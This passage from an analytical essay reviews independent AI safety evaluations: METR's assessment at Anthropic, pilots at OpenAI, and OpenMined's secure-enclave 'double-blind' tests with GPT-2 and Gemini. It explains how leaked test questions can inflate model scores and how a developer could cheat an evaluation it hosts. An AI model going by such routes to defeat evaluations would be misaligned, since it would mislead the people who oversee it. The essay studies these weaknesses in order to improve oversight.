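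The criticism about staff is the most serious, because an employee can tell an evaluator which question to ask. Some restrictions are still reasonable. Charnock and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators' access to what their assessment requires, so an assessment would not be superficial just because evaluators couldn't see every internal message. Requiring the company's involvement before an employee can speak is harder to defend, since employees with concerns about the company may then stay silent.

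The pilots have a mixed record on independence. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, which partly resolves the conflict between resources and independence described in the ASPIRE paper. But OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff members. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also published the areas it wanted assessors to examine and the principles it wanted them to follow. METR has more freedom to choose its questions. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can set its own priorities when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.

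#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn has already produced a report, so it is a better test of what happens to the results. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company studying how much AI was speeding up its research, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free computing credit from Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

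METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

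This is a legitimate concern, and the ASPIRE paper itself warns that information about a model can spread dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also did not prevent METR from criticising the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence.

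The redactions still matter because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can learn how METR interpreted it, but they cannot check whether they would have agreed. A right to remove anything non-public is much broader than the narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is a partial remedy. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over the company. Transluce's published terms do not provide for sharing the findings with a regulator.

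## Trials with AI developers and wider policy work, 2024 to 2026

An outside evaluator who tests a model through its developer's interface has to show the developer the test questions. If those questions then end up in training data, a later model may score well because it was trained on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Evaluators could keep their questions secret by running the model themselves, but they would need its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which developers rarely agree to hand over.

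OpenMined has tried to solve both problems by putting the model and the questions on a machine that neither side can inspect. It tested this in 2024 with substitutes for the confidential material and in 2026 with the real material. Strahm is an author of the reports on both trials, but neither report describes her contribution.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

A company that rents out computers could in principle read whatever its customers process on them, or run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. A secure enclave is hardware designed to prevent both. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so someone who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

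Attestation, the enclave's signed proof of the software it is running, lets users detect whether the program has been swapped. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip for signing messages, and publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature is genuine. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. It signs these hashes together with a random number from the person checking, which prevents anyone from reusing an old proof. If the software is open source and always compiles to the same file, the checker can build her own copy, compare the hashes, and send her data only if they match.

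Two millionaires could use such a machine to find out which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. They would agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs the name of whoever sent the larger one and deletes everything. Each would check the attestation and then send the size of their fortune over an encrypted connection.

An AI evaluation is harder because the program itself contains secrets. The developer's code may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. OpenMined's solution lets either side black out parts of its code if a software check confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include functions that add or multiply tables of numbers, but not functions that send data over a network. Both sides must approve the code before any of it runs.

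Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the company hosting it will not work together against them. They also have to trust the software inside the enclave, because a flaw in any layer could leak data.

### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic

OpenMined ran the first trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical two-organisation test of the enclave in NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI. The trial used GPT-2, the 2019 model from OpenMined's tutorial, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential tests.

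The procedure extended the PySyft workflow to two owners. Anthropic and AISI each set up a server holding their own asset and a mock version of it. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The model and the questions then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which ran the evaluation, sent the researcher the result and shut down.

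Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4 percent, so the authors concluded that future research should focus on shortening the approval process. The full process probably took longer than 28 minutes, because timing began only once the right people were talking to each other. The authors had also intended to assess how long each organisation needed to get permission to take part, but they give no figure.

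The pilot left several technical problems unsolved. The researcher could see the whole structure of the model, which is harmless for GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a commercial model. Large models need many linked processors, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model. Earlier enclaves had proved vulnerable to such side-channel attacks, and the H100's enclave was still in public testing. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

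The House of Representatives' bipartisan task force on AI soon described the pilot in a report as a test of how several parties could "access advanced models and nonpublic data". OpenMined's *Balancing Innovation and Privacy*, a post under Strahm's name, quotes the report. The description matches the pilot's purpose, but a reader could easily conclude that the pilot had used such material. The post does not mention that the model was GPT-2 or that the data was public.

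### The Gemini test, 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material. Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier models, used prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. According to Fortune (2026), the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched AVERI in January. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

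The MLCommons prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google sent the model's weights to an H100 enclave on its own cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff read and judged. The fictional auditor in OpenMined's tutorial, by contrast, received only scores.

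Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts AVERI used or how often Gemini gave a harmful answer. Their result is that the evaluation took place and that organisations with something to lose agreed to it, which the 2024 pilot could not establish. The paper offers no evidence about how safe Gemini is. It also does not show how much difference secrecy makes. Measuring that would require comparing Gemini's scores on secret prompts with its scores on equally difficult prompts that had already leaked.

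Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The paper supports a weaker claim. Gemini depends on some proprietary functions that the team considered too difficult to replace for this project, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code and the approved list could not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot build an identical copy to check its hash because the build requires private signing keys. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation.

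Google therefore owned the model, hosted the enclave and vouched for what was running in it. This arrangement should still prevent prompts from leaking into training data by accident, but it protects much less well against a company determined to cheat. The 2024 pilot was better designed in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, and neither company had a stake in the evaluation.

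Attestation identifies software, so it does not by itself prove that Google loaded the weights of the Gemini model its customers use. Evaluators could look for differences by sending the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and to the public service.

The paper's own phrase "mutual secrecy" describes this arrangement more accurately than "double-blind", which is misleading. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who received the drug, so their expectations cannot affect the result. AVERI's staff knew they were judging Gemini. A truly blind evaluation would also hide from the assessors which company's model had written each response.

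The trial was a collaboration among organisations with close ties. Fifteen of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Google for early funding and Brundage for helping to guide PySyft. These ties don't make the technical account unreliable, and the paper discloses most of the weaknesses above, but an attempt by outsiders to break the system would be better evidence of its security.

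The paper still describes legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Larger models would also need clusters of enclaves, whereas Flash-Lite ran on a single processor. Because both sides have to approve the code, a developer can still refuse an unwelcome test, which is the veto the ASPIRE paper warned about.

The US government is exploring the same methods. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the federal standards agency. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. The work will inform voluntary standards, so developers could still refuse a test.

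### Sending questions to the data

OpenMined was calling Strahm its Head of Policy by February 2025. A biography published with an essay later that year gives the same title, which is the latest on the public record. *Double Blind Evals* still lists her at OpenMined in November 2026 but doesn't include job titles. In 2023 she had argued for access to answers instead of data, and most of her posts from these years apply that argument to new areas of policy.

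One of these areas was the federal data she had written about in 2021. *Executive Order 14243* (2025) promoted data sharing between agencies to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud. *Eliminating Silos Without Sacrificing Privacy*, which OpenMined published under Strahm's name, argues that agencies can do this responsibly only if they have the infrastructure to analyse data where it already is. The post relies on a 2022 report by a federal advisory committee, which recommended this approach for the National Secure Data Service. Strahm had called for that service in her playbook, and Congress authorised it in 2022.

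The argument works well for statistics but less well for the order's stated aims. If the government wants to know how often it pays benefits to people who have died, a program could compare the payment and death records and return only a count, but officials would need names to stop the payments.

Critics of the order also worried about what the government would do with the data. The ACLU (2025), a civil liberties organisation, warned that consolidating federal data would expand surveillance under future presidents of either party. POGO, a government watchdog, argued that the order served deportation goals at the expense of privacy. OpenMined's approach would reduce the risk of theft, since there would be no central copy to steal. But officials could still approve a program that returned the names and addresses of a group they wanted to deport, without moving the databases. Protection against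 such uses depends on who may approve a question and on what grounds, which the post does not discuss.

Her post on the House task force has a similar gap. In it, she calls PETs one of the most promising ways to balance the usefulness of data with privacy, and welcomes the task force's interest in using them to give people access to data. She also notes that the US still had no comprehensive privacy law and that Americans had little recourse for many privacy harms. PETs do not make up for these missing protections, because they give nobody a right to refuse data collection or seek compensation.

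Strahm's posts on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, data and software, offer some evidence of how remote analysis works in practice. The pilot started in January 2024 with OpenMined as a partner, and by 2025 it had supported more than 460 projects. In March 2026, OpenMined's *Two Years In* described one completed OpenMined project, a study of student retention at Concordia University Wisconsin that used protected education records from more than one institution. Another project, with Indiana University, had just been approved. It will use small language models inside secure enclaves to remove identifying details from medical records.

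According to the post, progress was slow because researchers needed training and continuing help in addition to a list of tools on a website, and because the programme had rejected some proposals without a clear way to appeal. The need for so much help could limit who benefits. OpenMined's *One Year In* reports that 69 percent of requests to NAIRR came from universities in the top category for research activity, and only 5 percent from nonprofits.

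*Two Years In* also claims that if privacy-preserving AI can work in healthcare, it can work anywhere. Healthcare is a hard test of privacy because the law protects medical records strictly. But cooperation is easier to get from a hospital that joins a research project, which usually wants the answer, than from an AI company, which may not want to know what an audit would find.

### Sharing control of AI models

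In 2024 NTIA invited public comments on whether developers should release the weights of powerful models for anyone to download. OpenMined submitted a response while Strahm was on its small policy team. The response has no named author, so it shows the organisation's position but not necessarily hers.

OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* criticizes closed models for leaving all decisions about their use to one company, and open models for leaving them to whoever downloads the model. It proposes putting the model in a secure enclave that allows only the uses a chosen group approves. For example, a company, a regulator and an ethics committee could each have a vote, with two votes enough to approve a use. If any two people out of millions could approve a use, the model would feel almost open.

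If any two people can approve a use, as in that last example, someone planning an attack needs only one accomplice. A stricter rule would stop more attackers but also more legitimate users, so the enclave allows many levels of access between open and closed but doesn't remove the conflict between preventing attacks and allowing legitimate use. Open weights also let people study and change a model without anyone's permission. MLCommons, which later supplied the prompts for the Gemini test, told NTIA that AI safety required developers to remain free to release open weights.

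OpenMined's other proposal was to separate dangerous knowledge from the rest of a model. OpenMined cites RETRO, a DeepMind model that looks up text in a database as it answers. RETRO performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-3 at one twenty-fifth of the size. A company worried about biological weapons could leave biology out of the database and release everything else. But anyone can change RETRO's database in minutes or hours on an ordinary processor, a feature OpenMined praises, so a malicious user could put the biology back.

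OpenMined acknowledged that the complete system did not exist and estimated that both technologies could be ready for large-scale use in two to three years. The Gemini test, a little over two years later, showed that an enclave can run a proprietary model, but it did not involve any vote on how people may use such a model.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, OpenMined emphasized checking whether companies had kept their promises. Strahm and Trask presented the Christchurch Call project, one of 50 projects the Paris Peace Forum had selected. OpenMined's *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* claims that its submission to a consultation before the summit inspired four recommendations, including international auditing standards and a report card on companies' commitments. A report card would work for specific promises, such as testing every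 model before release, because an auditor can ask for the test records. But a promise to develop AI responsibly can't be graded until someone defines what that means, which PETs cannot do.

### Attribution-based control

In 2025, Strahm and Trask wrote *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The essay, the fullest statement of her own views in this period, disputes the common claim that developers have used up the available training data. The largest training set they found, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was about 180 terabytes. They put the world's digitised data at about 180 zettabytes, a billion times as much.

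They argue that owners withhold data because selling it means giving up control of a copy, and every buyer becomes a possible competitor. Their remedy, attribution-based control, requires an AI system to let data owners control which predictions their data supports and let users control which sources contribute to the answers they receive. For example, a hospital might train its own section of a model on its records inside an enclave. When a doctor chose the hospital as a source, that section would help answer her question and the hospital would earn a fee, much as musicians earn royalties.

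Comparing volumes exaggerates the opportunity, because a count of bytes includes video footage, backups and duplicates. But even if only a millionth of the data were useful, that would still be 180 petabytes, a thousand times Meta's training set.

Payment is a more serious problem. Suppose a model learns to recognise a rare disease from the records of 50 hospitals. Removing any one hospital's records might hardly change the model's answers, so a fee based on each hospital's effect would be close to zero, even though the records are valuable together. Trask and Strahm want owners to earn money each time their data provides value, but they do not propose a way to measure that value, so a hospital cannot tell whether sharing is worth the trouble.

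The essay also overstates how ready the technology is. It calls attribution-based control "an achievable present reality" and compares the computing overhead of the privacy technologies to that of ordinary web encryption. The comparison is reasonable for secure enclaves, which slow a processor by less than 5 percent, but the design also includes computing on encrypted data, which is far slower. OpenMined had told NTIA in 2024 that some privacy-enhancing technologies still had performance problems.

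Trask and Strahm's main recommendation is more cautious. They want DARPA, the US defence research agency, to assemble the parts and test whether they work together. The National Science Foundation would then subsidise early users, and NIST would develop international standards. OpenMined would be an obvious candidate for such funding.

They also warned that AI progress could stagnate without access to far more data. It has not stagnated so far, so developers have less need to adopt attribution-based control than the essay implied. The better argument for it is that it would give data owners control and a share of the income.
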